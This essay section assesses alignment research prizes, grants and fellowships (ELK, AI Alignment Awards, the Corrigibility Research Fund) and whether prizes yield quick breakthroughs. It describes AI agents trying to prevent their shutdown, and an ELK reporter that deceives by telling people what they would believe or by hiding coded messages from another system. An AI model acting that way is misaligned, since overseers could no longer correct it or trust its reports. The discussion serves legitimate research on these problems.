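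The organisers replied that they had chosen people who understood the two problems, which few researchers had studied in depth. Langosco was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and Soares was first author of a foundational paper on corrigibility. The organisers agreed that exact criteria and a varied panel are better, other things being equal, but said nobody had yet defined these problems well enough for exact criteria. Before the launch, they had asked several machine-learning researchers for comments, and none had said the contest looked extremely strange. Most importantly, the organisers were not mainly trying to attract established researchers.

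Jan was not convinced, and guessed that more than 60 per cent of the people in their own laboratory would react badly if they looked at the judging panel. Nobody has counted the researchers who stayed away. But the organisers' last point is a good answer for a contest aimed at students, who are less likely to check the judges' publications, though it would be a poor one for a large prize meant to draw leading scientists from other fields.

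Another commenter, who had worked on corrigibility for years, associated two of the judges with the belief that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat more modest proposals. He offered to join the panel to balance it. He thought researchers had already solved most of the technical side of corrigibility, and that the main difficulty was getting companies to use the solutions. A panel that shared his view would probably have chosen different winners. He also thought it odd to call a competition for 500-word essays a research contest.

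When judges share a belief like this, adding more judges does not help much. Suppose each judge has an accuracy of 0.5. If their errors are independent, the average of four judges' scores has an accuracy of 0.76. If half of the variation in their errors comes from a shared belief, the average of four has an accuracy of only 0.59, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 0.63.

An organiser can reduce this shared error by choosing judges who disagree about what the problem is. Their scores will agree less often, but averaging them will cancel more of their mistakes. A single judge can only try to be fair to people with opposing views. When a commenter on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* said that public work on corrigibility does harm, the fund's organiser replied that some of the prize money had already gone to a critic.

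## What alignment prizes have found, compared with grants and fellowships

The AI Alignment Prize ran four times between November 2017 and December 2018. Paul Christiano funded it and organised it with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev. Entrants could submit any technical, philosophical or strategic idea about alignment that they had recently posted in public. *Announcement* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) reports that the first round drew more than 40 entries, far more than the organisers had hoped for, and that they raised the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000.

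| Round | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Prize money per entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November to December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | about $375 |
| January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The payments add up to $60,000, although the summary on LessWrong, the forum that hosted the prize, gives the total as $50,000.

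The number of entries fell by three-quarters in a year. Some of the fall may come from a change in counting, because Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) reported the number of participants for the third round and then limited each person to one entry in the fourth. But most of it must be real, since they ended the prize in *Announcement*, their post on the fourth round, because fewer people were taking part each time.

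One of the organisers explained in the comments that the first rounds had drawn people by their novelty and that the prize offered too little money and prestige to keep them. The organiser thought that nobody does good safety work for a mere chance at $5,000, and that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. A reader objected that the number of entries should have levelled off, since everyone's chance of winning improves when others drop out. The last column of the table shows that the money per entry did rise fivefold, as the reader's argument implied, but people still stayed away.

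A better explanation came from an entrant, who suggested that about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research made an attempt at the start, then gave up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. Others said they felt they were competing with professionals who already had funding.

### Who won the early rounds

They had some reason to feel this. Fourteen people won or shared the 17 awards. Eight of the awards, worth $38,000 in total, went to Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner, counting one that Garrabrant shared with a colleague. Repeated wins suggest ability, though mostly the same judges chose the winners each time. Garrabrant and Kosoy already worked at MIRI, so finding them didn't require a contest. The organisers listed affiliations for the first two rounds, and three of the ten winners in those rounds had none.

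After the fourth round, a commenter looked through the awards and saw no winner who worked full time on anything but alignment. Turner replied that he had been researching molecule design. He had developed his winning idea, a way to stop an AI system from causing side effects, in his spare time, working five to ten hours a week.

Turner is the person the prize is most likely to have discovered, but he had another way into the field. He had worked on the same idea for his application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. By the time he won again, he had interned at CHAI, which reported the win as a former intern's success (CHAI, 2019).

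The prize got some established researchers to write. Garrabrant's first winning post had sat about a fifth finished in his drafts folder for months, and he said he would probably not have completed it otherwise. Finishing it also got him writing in public more generally. Kosoy said she dislikes publishing anything without a substantial theorem, so without the prize she would have written the essay explaining her research programme much later or not at all. The judges praised that essay for making her work accessible. A funder could have got the same useful effects by asking the two researchers for essays.

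Other awards seem to have gone to work that would have been done anyway. The first prize in the second round went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper, and a reader asked why Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) would reward work that was obviously already under way. A reply written from the funder's side said that a rule against such awards would give every winner a reason to pretend they had done the work because of the prize, and that it would save money only by taking it from people who do good alignment work.

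Another commenter argued that the organisers had stopped too soon. If ability is heavy-tailed, the people already at the top should win at first. Promising newcomers will work to compete with them only once they trust that the prize money will continue, which could take more than a year. The commenter thought that anyone who expected newcomers to beat the best current work within six months must believe that alignment is quite tractable and that the ability to do it is common. This is a fair point about the design, and it is also a reason to doubt that one large prize will quickly find an exceptional researcher.

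### A contest to find honest answers

In early 2022 Christiano's research group, ARC, offered much more money for work on a single problem, which was to find a training method that gets an AI system to report what it knows. This problem is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

Suppose a camera films a diamond in a vault, and an AI system called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show next. A thief steals the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, playing a video of it. The predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond, though its internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. ARC wants to train a second system, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

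Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters do equally well on those cases. One, which ARC calls the direct translator, puts the predictor's internal information into words. The other, the human simulator, gives the answer a person watching the footage would believe. They disagree only when people are mistaken, which is when the answer matters most. If the human simulator is simpler, training will tend to produce it.

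ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the ways in which known methods could fail and asked for a method that survived all of them. An entry qualified for $5,000, even if it did not solve the problem, as long as ARC had to think of a new kind of failure to defeat it. This rule gave judges a fairly definite test of partial progress on a problem that nobody knew how to solve. Entrants could also use it to rule out ideas that were not worth submitting.

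One popular idea shows how the rule worked. Many people proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI system, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. A true description of the vault should help more than a description of what a fooled person believes. But the reporter could hide a code in its phrasing, so that "yes" and "yes, it is" carried different messages to the other system. ARC thought the reporter could almost always do this, and gave such entries only an honourable mention. Better entries limited the reporter to a few possible answers and checked that the answers were consistent with each other. ARC could defeat these only by assuming that the reporter could hide its code in claims that nothing else would contradict, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. These entries won prizes because that assumption was more pessimistic than any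 on the list.

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top award of $50,000. ARC had reserved it for a proposal that it had not considered and that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to defeat.

ARC said that several entries contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before, and that the number and quality of proposals surprised it. But most proposals explored approaches that ARC had also considered. About 90 per cent fell into a small number of families, and ARC had not expected them to be so similar.

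This is a disappointing return on $274,000 for someone who wants new ideas, but it is more encouraging for a talent search. ARC had been working on the problem for about nine months, and many entrants reached similar ideas within weeks, which suggests that able newcomers can catch up with a specialist team quickly. ARC's report helped them, though, by describing several strategies and explaining why each one failed. ARC had also said beforehand that a major aim was to support people while they learned enough to contribute, and that it would reward good ideas it already knew.

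ARC admitted that its judging standards differed between the two halves of the contest, and warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. When one entrant complained that ARC had rejected his idea for a flaw it did not have, the person replying for ARC conceded that he had misremembered the proposal and might have misunderstood it.

### The shutdown problem

AI Alignment Awards announced its results in 2023. It chose seven of 118 entries for final prizes worth $61,000 in total, and offered $1,000 for each honourable mention. The largest prize was $16,000, though the maximum was $100,000.

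Elliott Thornley, then a philosopher at Oxford, won the $16,000. He wanted an AI agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, never tries to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise does its job well. He proved that, under fairly weak conditions, more useful agents will try to influence the button in more situations. To avoid this, a designer has to break one of the conditions, so Thornley looked through them for one that would be safe to break.

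He settled on completeness, the condition that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. People often violate this condition. Suppose someone cannot choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician. If the two careers were exactly equal to her, an extra $100 a year for doctors would make her choose medicine. She would probably still be undecided, which philosophers call having a preferential gap.

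Thornley proposed building agents with such a gap between any two futures that differ in when the button is pressed. An ordinary agent that can get more reward by running for longer has a reason to block the button. An agent with the gap does not prefer the longer future, even when it offers more reward, so it has no reason to use resources to bring that future about. To train an agent to have this gap, Thornley would put it in the same situation many times and reward it for choosing the earlier and later press about equally often.

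Nate Soares, whose theorems Thornley had generalised, called the entry a great start but wanted it to be much more concise. Thornley kept working on the proposal. In 2024 he published his theorems in a philosophy journal, and he and several colleagues tried the training method on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. The agents learned to choose fairly evenly between shorter and longer runs while still collecting coins well. However, agents in a small grid cannot form plans to disable a button, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the method would work on an advanced system.

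The second-largest prize for work on shutdown, $11,000, went to Maximilian Snyder for proving that two attractive requirements conflict. The first is that if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the better average result. The second is that if one action gives a better result than another whether or not the agent is shut down, the agent should prefer that action.

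| Action | Chance of shutdown | Result if shut down | Result if not | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| B | 10% | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
| C | 90% | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| D | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2.0 |

The first requirement means that the agent prefers A to B and C to D, and the second means that it prefers B to C and D to A. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent can never settle on an action. Soares expected the proof to help check other people's proposals, because anyone who claims to have solved the shutdown problem must say which requirement they give up.

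The judges' comments on other winners suggest that they were partly rewarding entrants' ability as researchers. John Wentworth wrote that Thane Ruthenis's proposal was not particularly promising, as Ruthenis recognised, but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. The organisers would have had little reason to pay Ruthenis $11,000 for it unless they were also looking for future researchers.

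Not every winner was new to alignment research. Ethan Perez and three colleagues won $6,000 for a paper on using language models to write tests of other language models. Perez was already an established researcher and had advised the contest, so the organisers divided the money among the other three. The paper would clearly have been written without the prize.

### Paying for examples, or for a future colleague

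Some contests ask for examples of a problem instead of solutions to it, which makes judging easier. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 asked for tasks on which larger language models perform worse than smaller ones. The organisers could check an entry by running it on models of different sizes. They had up to $250,000 to give, but made only 11 awards, all in the lowest of three tiers.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, offered a bounty for reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing goals that their users did not intend. It received 295 submissions and rewarded nine. Such contests mainly suit people who are good at running experiments and noticing odd results, so a funder looking for someone to invent a new approach to alignment would learn less from them.

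In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $20,000 for essays of up to 1,000 words and said that the "not-so-secret point" was to hire a research collaborator. His questions concerned the economics and politics of AI, so this was not an alignment prize, but its design fits a talent search well. He told people not to worry about lacking expertise, because he wanted someone who could learn unfamiliar subjects fast. Entrants did not have to want the job, and winning did not guarantee an offer. The $20,000 therefore bought him a list of people to talk to, and he could still turn down a winner who had just been lucky.

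### What the winners did next

The best evidence that alignment prizes can find talent comes from ARC's ELK contest. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers the 30 proposals that 25 people had submitted by mid-January 2022. ARC counted eight winners, who received $70,000 in total, but its list names seven different people because Jacob Hilton appears twice. Sam Marks, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard, won the most, $20,000, and later became an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Hilton, who later joined ARC, won $10,000 alone and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel.

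Only Marks's case matches the story supporters of prizes tell, in which a mathematician tries an alignment problem, does well and stays. Hilton already worked at OpenAI when he entered, so the contest may have served him more as a long job interview than as an introduction to the field. ARC would also have given $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, but he could not accept it because he sat on ARC's board. His success shows that people who do not do technical research for a living could produce good entries, but he had already followed the field for years.

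ARC also paid four people for proposals they had made before the contest opened. The largest of these awards, $5,000, went to David Dalrymple, who now funds research for the UK government. John Maxwell received $2,000. He had won the same amount four years earlier in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, when he had no affiliation.

A small award can go to someone who later does important work. Jan Betley received a $1,000 honourable mention from AI Alignment Awards. Two years later he was first author of a widely discussed paper on emergent misalignment, which found that training a language model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. Judges looking for talent may therefore want to keep in touch with many entrants, not just the winners, since a single score is a noisy guide to ability.

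All these people are easy to remember because they succeeded. Most winners are much less well known, and nobody seems to have followed every entrant to see who stayed in the field. Even a complete record would leave open the main question of what the winners would have done without the prize. Someone who spends weeks on a proposal about eliciting latent knowledge is already interested in alignment, and might have applied for a job or a fellowship instead.

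A researcher could estimate how winning a prize affects whether people stay in alignment by comparing those who narrowly won with those who narrowly missed out. Suppose 60 per cent of the 32 ELK prizewinners stayed, compared with 40 per cent of the 24 who received honourable mentions. With groups this small, the gap of 20 percentage points would have a standard error of 13 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The comparison would also leave out the effect of entering. It would miss people who did not win but stayed because entering had taught them about the field, such as the AI Alignment Awards entrant who said that the contest had forced them to read more about the problem.

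### One fund that gives both prizes and grants

The Corrigibility Research Fund, which Harms started in 2026, allows a direct comparison because one person awards both kinds of funding for the same subject. In July, the fund gave six researchers $27,000 in prizes, an average of $4,500 each. In September, it gave out $48,000, more than the $40,000 planned in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, and it should give out at least $60,000 more in December.

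In its first round, the Corrigibility Research Fund received over 100 applications asking for about $2.5 million in total. Harms chose eight and gave them $132,000. The grants ranged from $1,500, for a doctor to run a small pilot study, to $35,000, for graduate student Ian Kahn to build a test of corrigible behaviour.

The grants reached newer people than the prizes could. Harms writes that many grantees are not established in AI safety and may well produce little of importance. Harms regards this risk as a good sign, because one of the fund's main purposes is to help outsiders enter the field. One grantee founded a robotics company and wants to change careers. Two others, a recent philosophy graduate in Beijing and an economist at Princeton, are working together on a mathematical definition of corrigibility.

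Harms also learned about applicants in ways that a contest rarely allows. The robotics founder's first proposal looked too much like work Anthropic was already doing, but Harms invited him to a research group, talked with him, and was impressed by how independently he thought. The philosopher and the economist first sent in a marginal application, which is the version that would have counted in a contest with one deadline. They sent in a much better one after Harms pushed them to think harder about the concept.

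Two of the eight grantees, Kahn and an undergraduate named Ben Saudek, first wrote to Harms after hearing him on the 80,000 Hours podcast. This supports the idea that publicity matters more than the size of the award. But a podcast interview costs a funder almost nothing, so a funder may be able to get the publicity without offering a prize.

The selection still depended on one person's judgement. Harms says in the Corrigibility Research Fund's *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* that he had never made grants before. It is also far too early to know whether any of the eight will do important work.

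### Larger grants and fellowships

The Alignment Project works on a much larger scale. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. It funded 60, or about one in 13 of all applications. The £27 million available averages about £450,000 per project.

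Several of the grantees are the kind of outsider that supporters of large prizes hope to attract. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, leading economists, are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. Among other things, they are studying what developers gain by deliberately making a system forget, something no one can do to a person. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a training method for AI systems whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, so that developers can better predict the result.

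An ordinary research grant let these researchers keep their jobs and apply their existing skills to a new problem. None of them needed a $5 million fellowship or a chance at a grand prize. Such grants may be the cheapest way to interest senior people, though they don't commit them to alignment once the money runs out. They also favour people who already have a university's support and know how to write a proposal. AISI had promised to open another round in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

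The AI Safety Fund pays about as much per project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that 11 grantees shared more than $5 million, an average of more than $450,000 each. They include Apollo Research, an established AI safety organisation, and the California Institute of Technology.

Fellowships are better suited to finding junior researchers, because they pay people while they learn and let others watch them work. OpenAI's first external safety fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports that fellows receive a stipend, computing power and advice from OpenAI staff, and should produce a substantial piece of research by the end. Applicants need no particular qualifications, but they do need letters of reference,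 which favors people who already know somebody in research. The ELK contest was open to anyone who shared a document.

MATS, the best-known alignment fellowship, reports that about four-fifths of its alumni work in AI safety. No comparable figure exists for the prizes, because their organisers did not track entrants. But people apply to MATS because they want to work in the field, and it chooses those who seem most likely to succeed, so many of its alumni would have entered the field without it. As with prizewinners, it is therefore unclear how many of them the programme brought into the field.

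### The cost of finding one researcher

Prizes look very cheap if one simply divides the money by the number of awards.

| Programme | Entries or applications | Awards | Average award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Alignment Prize, four rounds | about 99 | 17 | $3,500 |
| ELK, including honourable mentions | 197 | 56 | $4,900 |
| AI Alignment Awards, final prizes | 118 | 7 | $8,700 |
| Corrigibility prizes, July 2026 | none needed | 6 | $4,500 |
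| Corrigibility grants | over 100 | 8 | $16,500 |
| Alignment Project | over 800 | 60 | £450,000 |

But these averages measure different things. Most of a grant pays for future research. If that research is worth its price, the funder has spent only staff time, reading applications, to find the researcher. Prize money buys no further work, so a funder should count all of it, minus the value of the winning entries, as the cost of the search.

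Judges' time adds to the cost. An organiser of the AI Alignment Prize said that time, more than money, was the main expense. At $200 an hour, four hours of expert time on each of the 197 ELK proposals would have cost about $158,000, more than half the total awarded.

What a talent search really needs to know is the cost of each additional researcher, meaning someone who does alignment research because of the prize and would not have done it otherwise:

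cost per additional researcher = total cost / (awards × share new to the field × share who stay × share who would not have come anyway)

Suppose that half of the people who won ELK's 56 awards were new to alignment, that 40 per cent of those stayed, and that a quarter of those who stayed would not have come without the contest. The contest would then have added 2.8 researchers. Its total cost, including the judges' time, was $432,000, or about $154,000 per additional researcher. This is less than half the lowest salary that Anthropic has advertised for an alignment researcher, so the contest would have been good value for anyone who thinks the field is short of people.

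All three shares are guesses, and the last is the hardest to check. If only one in 20 of those who stayed joined the field because of the contest, it produced about half an additional researcher, and the cost per additional researcher rises to roughly $770,000. Organisers could narrow this range cheaply by surveying every entrant before the results come out and again two years later. The first survey would ask what they were doing before the contest and what they plan to do if they lose.

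## Whether a prize can bring a breakthrough quickly

Supporters of a very large alignment prize expect it to bring a breakthrough within months or a few years. To test that claim, we first have to define what counts as a breakthrough, because organisers can find something to praise in almost any contest. ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) took only a few months and gave 56 awards, but nobody won the top prize.

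A breakthrough can reasonably mean a result that specialists accept as removing an obstacle they had named before the contest. Some of those specialists must have had no part in organising the contest. A training method that reliably made an AI system report what it knows would qualify. A record test score would not qualify by itself, nor would the discovery of a talented newcomer. "Quickly" can mean within one or two years of the prize's announcement.

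A prize can be awarded years after the result it rewards. The mathematician Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional shapes, in 2002. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which had offered $1 million for a proof in 2000, did not award the prize until 2010, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The date of the result is a better measure of how fast the research went than the date of the award, which shows when the judges were satisfied.

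### How long well-known prizes took

| Prize | Goal | Announced | Awarded | Time to award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longitude | Find a ship's longitude at sea | 1714 | 1765 and 1773 | 51 to 59 years |
| Ansari X Prize | Fly a private crewed craft to space twice in two weeks | 1996 | 2004 | 8 years |
| Millennium Problems: Poincaré | Prove or refute the conjecture | 2000 | 2010 | 10 years |
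| Millennium Problems: the other six | Solve each problem | 2000 | no award by December 2026 | over 26 years |
| DARPA Grand Challenge | Send a driverless vehicle across a desert | 2002 | 2005 | about 3 years |
| Netflix Prize | Predict film ratings 10% more accurately | 2006 | 2009 | 3 years |
| Google Lunar X Prize | Land a private craft on the Moon and move it 500 metres | 2007 | never, closed in 2018 | none |
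| Vesuvius Challenge | Read passages from a sealed, carbonised scroll | 2023 | 2024 | 11 months |
| ARC Prize | Score 85% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 2025 | 2026 | under 2 years |

Only the Vesuvius Challenge clearly meets the definition. Its winners read more than 2,000 characters of Greek from a scroll that nobody could open without destroying it, and specialists in ancient papyri confirmed the reading. ARC Prize, an abstract puzzle contest unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, also produced results quickly. But its winners passed a threshold on a test, and it will take time to learn whether their methods removed an obstacle that matters beyond the test.

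### What the fast prizes had in common

The organisers of the fast prizes could easily check whether an entry had succeeded. Netflix held back a set of real ratings and scored each entry against them automatically. The Longitude prize also had a numerical target, but testing an entry required a voyage across the Atlantic. When John Harrison's watch passed its first test, the judges suspected luck and asked for a second test.

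Known methods were also nearly good enough to read the scrolls when the Vesuvius Challenge began. The computer scientist Brent Seales had spent about twenty years developing software to unroll scrolls from X-ray scans, and had already used it to read a different burnt scroll. The contestants' main task was to detect the ink, which barely showed in the scans. In 1714, by contrast, no clock could keep good enough time on a rolling ship, and Harrison spent decades building one that could.

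When attempts are cheap, many people can try, fail and try again. A student with a good computer could enter the Vesuvius Challenge, and smaller prizes along the way rewarded contestants for publishing their tools. In the first DARPA race, in 2004, the best vehicle covered only about seven miles, but five vehicles finished the next year's race. A Moon landing was just as easy to define, but each attempt would have cost more than most teams could raise.

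An exact goal and inexpensive attempts are not enough for a prize to bring a quick breakthrough if nobody has a workable method. Mathematicians need little equipment to attempt the Millennium Prize Problems, but six of the seven were still unsolved 25 years after the prizes were announced.

Parts of alignment meet all three conditions. In ARC's contest to estimate the average output of a neural network, scoring is automatic, existing methods already work on some networks, and attempts cost little. But the central problem of overseeing systems that people cannot check has no agreed test of success, and nobody knows how close existing methods are to solving it.

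Famous prizes are also a biased sample. Suppose sponsors offer 100 prizes and contestants win ten of them within two years. If people remember eight of those ten but only ten of the other 90, then 44 per cent of the prizes they remember will have been won within two years, although the true figure is 10 per cent. The economic historian Zorina Khan studied historical prizes in detail and found that many were less successful than people commonly believe. Sponsors also tend to choose goals they think someone can reach, so a fast win partly reflects a well-chosen goal.

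### An estimate for a very large alignment prize

In autumn 2022, a researcher at Rethink Priorities tried to estimate what an alignment prize of up to $1 billion would achieve. The study was a quick look at whether to start an organisation to run such a contest. The researcher spent about 16 hours on it, had no other experience with prizes and did not know technical alignment well, and warned that the study probably contained mistakes.

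The estimate starts from about 1,560 person-years of technical and non-technical AI safety work since 2000, by the author's count, or 3.1 million hours at 2,000 hours a year. For comparison, the author multiplied an estimate of one million hours spent on P versus NP, one of the seven Millennium Problems, by seven to get seven million hours for the whole set over about twenty years.

The author guessed that a reasonably successful alignment prize would attract one fortieth as much work as the Millennium Problems, or 175,000 hours. That was the median estimate, and the 95th percentile was one quarter as much work as the Millennium Problems, or 1.75 million hours over several years. The author doubted that a $1 billion prize would attract much more work than a $100 million one, so the smaller prize might attract nearly as much work for a tenth of the money.

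| Cost of each hour | $1 billion prize | $100 million prize, same hours | $100 million prize, 80% of the hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median: 175,000 hours | $5,700 | $570 | $710 |
| 95th percentile: 1.75 million hours | $570 | $57 | $71 |

These are the costs if somebody wins. An unclaimed prize would cost much less, but the author thought it could damage the reputation of alignment research, which was not yet an established field.

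The number of hours is the weakest part of the estimate. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* puts the work on P versus NP at 3,000 to 6,000 person-years, six to twelve times the figure used here. Scaling the estimate in proportion would raise the median to between one and two million hours. However, mathematicians did much of that work before the prize existed, and would have done much of the rest without it. Port notes in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that Perelman started on the Poincaré conjecture long before Clay offered any money, and then refused the million dollars.

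The author later thought existing alignment contests would have been a better basis for comparison. ELK attracted 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. If each proposal took 40 hours, which is only a guess, the contest attracted about 7,900 hours of work at $35 an hour. Reaching 175,000 hours would take 22 such contests and about $6 million in awards. A series of smaller contests might attract as much work as the median billion-dollar prize for far less money, if enough new people kept entering and the organisers could find enough judges.

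### What the prize would have to ask

The author was "mildly excited" about the idea, but only if organisers did it especially well. The main obstacle was the lack of a suitable question. The question would have to be important, hard, interesting to extremely able people, and possible for outsiders to answer, and a winner would have to be able to show clearly that they had succeeded. Outsiders would have little reason to spend months on a question if winning depended on five alignment researchers liking their answer.

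Some proposed questions came close to this standard. One was to explain every part of a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition system from 2014, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as an explanation. Another was to make image-recognition systems almost impossible to fool with deliberately altered pictures, without making them less accurate on ordinary ones. That question is easy to score if the organisers keep trying new ways to alter the pictures.

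Before launching the contest, the author would want nearly all alignment researchers to agree that the question was right, the people it was meant to attract to respond well, and someone highly sceptical of alignment prizes to criticise the plan. These checks would reduce the risk of thousands of hours of work going in a useless direction. But near agreement may be impossible in this field, because some people expect trial and error to be enough and others think no existing approach works.

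The author also wondered whether large salaries would be a better use of the money. A salary pays for full-time work, while a prize may bring in ten hours of work from someone who then loses interest. The contest would also have to attract people not already working on alignment, or it would mainly move existing researchers from one question to another.

### The chance of a solution

The log-uniform formula, which treats every doubling of effort as equally likely to solve a problem, can turn these hours into a probability. With 3.1 million hours of past work and a maximum difficulty 1,000 times as large, the median prize has this chance of success:

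ln((3.1 + 0.175) / 3.1) / ln(1,000) = 0.8%

The optimistic case, with 1.75 million hours, gives 6.5 per cent. The median prize would give the same figure if each of its hours were worth ten ordinary ones, as believers in exceptional talent might expect. The author argued more cautiously that prize hours would not be much less valuable than past hours, because a prize could attract brilliant people from other fields. But newcomers spend some of their time learning the subject and repeating one another's ideas, as most ELK entrants did, so an average prize hour may well be worth less than an ordinary one.

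The field has grown since 2022. Nobody has an exact count, but if 1,000 people have worked on AI safety, as the study broadly defines it, in each of the four years since, they have added eight million hours. At that rate, the median prize would add about as much work as the field does in a month. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives a higher estimate of the work done on alignment so far, about 10,000 person-years, or 20 million hours.

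| Past work | 175,000 hours | 1.75 million hours, or 175,000 worth ten each | 1.75 million hours worth ten each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 million hours | 0.8% | 6.5% | 27% |
| 11.1 million hours | 0.2% | 2.1% | 14% |
| 20 million hours | 0.1% | 1.2% | 9% |

Each row assumes a maximum difficulty of 1,000 times the past work, so the maximum rises from row to row. Keeping it at the 3.1 billion hours implied by the first row makes little difference. With 20 million hours already spent, the median prize would have a 0.2 per cent chance and the optimistic one 1.7 per cent.

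These chances also limit how many people should want to enter. At $200 an hour, 175,000 hours of work is worth $35 million, but a 0.8 per cent chance of winning $1 billion is worth only $8 million to all the entrants together, so most of them would need another motive. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had one when he spent more than $20 million on the spacecraft that won the $10 million Ansari X Prize. He got a place in the history of spaceflight, but people who fail to solve alignment would get nothing comparable.

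The formula estimates the chance of solving the whole problem, but a breakthrough needs to remove only one obstacle, so a prize can look much better when judged by its chance of producing one. Suppose people have put 50 person-years, or 100,000 hours, into a narrow obstacle. The median prize would nearly triple that effort. If the obstacle takes at most 1,000 times the past work, the prize would have about a 15 per cent chance of removing it. If the maximum is instead the one for the whole field in the first row, the chance would still be about 10 per cent.

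A neglected question with a precise answer is therefore a much better target for a prize than alignment as a whole. But 175,000 hours is a lot of work to attract to a narrow question, and a two-year limit would exclude some of it. The estimate also assumes that a solution exists and that the judges would recognise it.

### What AI systems did to the Millennium Problems

Clay's prizes had been open for 26 years when AI systems began to produce solutions in 2026. That September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep moving smoothly. OpenAI's proof shows that a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which counts as an answer under Clay's official wording. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million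 Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it the most important mathematical proof by an AI model so far, if it holds up.

Claims about two other problems followed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread. OpenAI announced a solution to half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics.

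| Problem | Who announced a solution | State of checking in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | OpenAI, 8 September | OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, but its written paper describes a different argument |
| Navier–Stokes, without a force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November | The authors had not released a data file that others need to check it |
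| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, 20 November | Two groups certified the computer-checked proof the next day |
| Yang–Mills, existence half | OpenAI, 26 October | Five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November; the other half remains open |

Clay has accepted none of these for a prize. It will consider a solution only after at least two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. In September, Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the fluid problem as having "apparently been settled". In its December *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute looked forward to a struggle for human understanding of the Riemann proof and still defended an unhurried process. Under such rules, an alignment contest could not pay for a breakthrough within two years, even if it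 produced one in that time.

The Navier–Stokes effort shows how much work AI systems can do in a few days. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set an unreleased model on all six remaining problems and increased the number of copies from about 100 to as many as 10,000. The copies worked for about 88 hours and cost millions of dollars. That is at most 880,000 hours of AI work, five times the human hours Rethink Priorities expected from a median prize. An hour of AI work is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, but the comparison shows how quickly attempts at such problems have become cheap.

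The successes also resemble the faster prizes in that earlier work had brought the solutions within reach. The Riemann proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. The Yang–Mills proof uses techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, thinks that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no such starting point for the other half of the problem and guesses that a solution is far off.

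The prize money seems to have had little influence. OpenAI said it would not claim the million dollars, which was less than it spent on computing. But it did choose its six targets from Clay's list. A list of prestigious, precisely stated alignment problems might attract the same attention from AI companies, even with small prizes or none.

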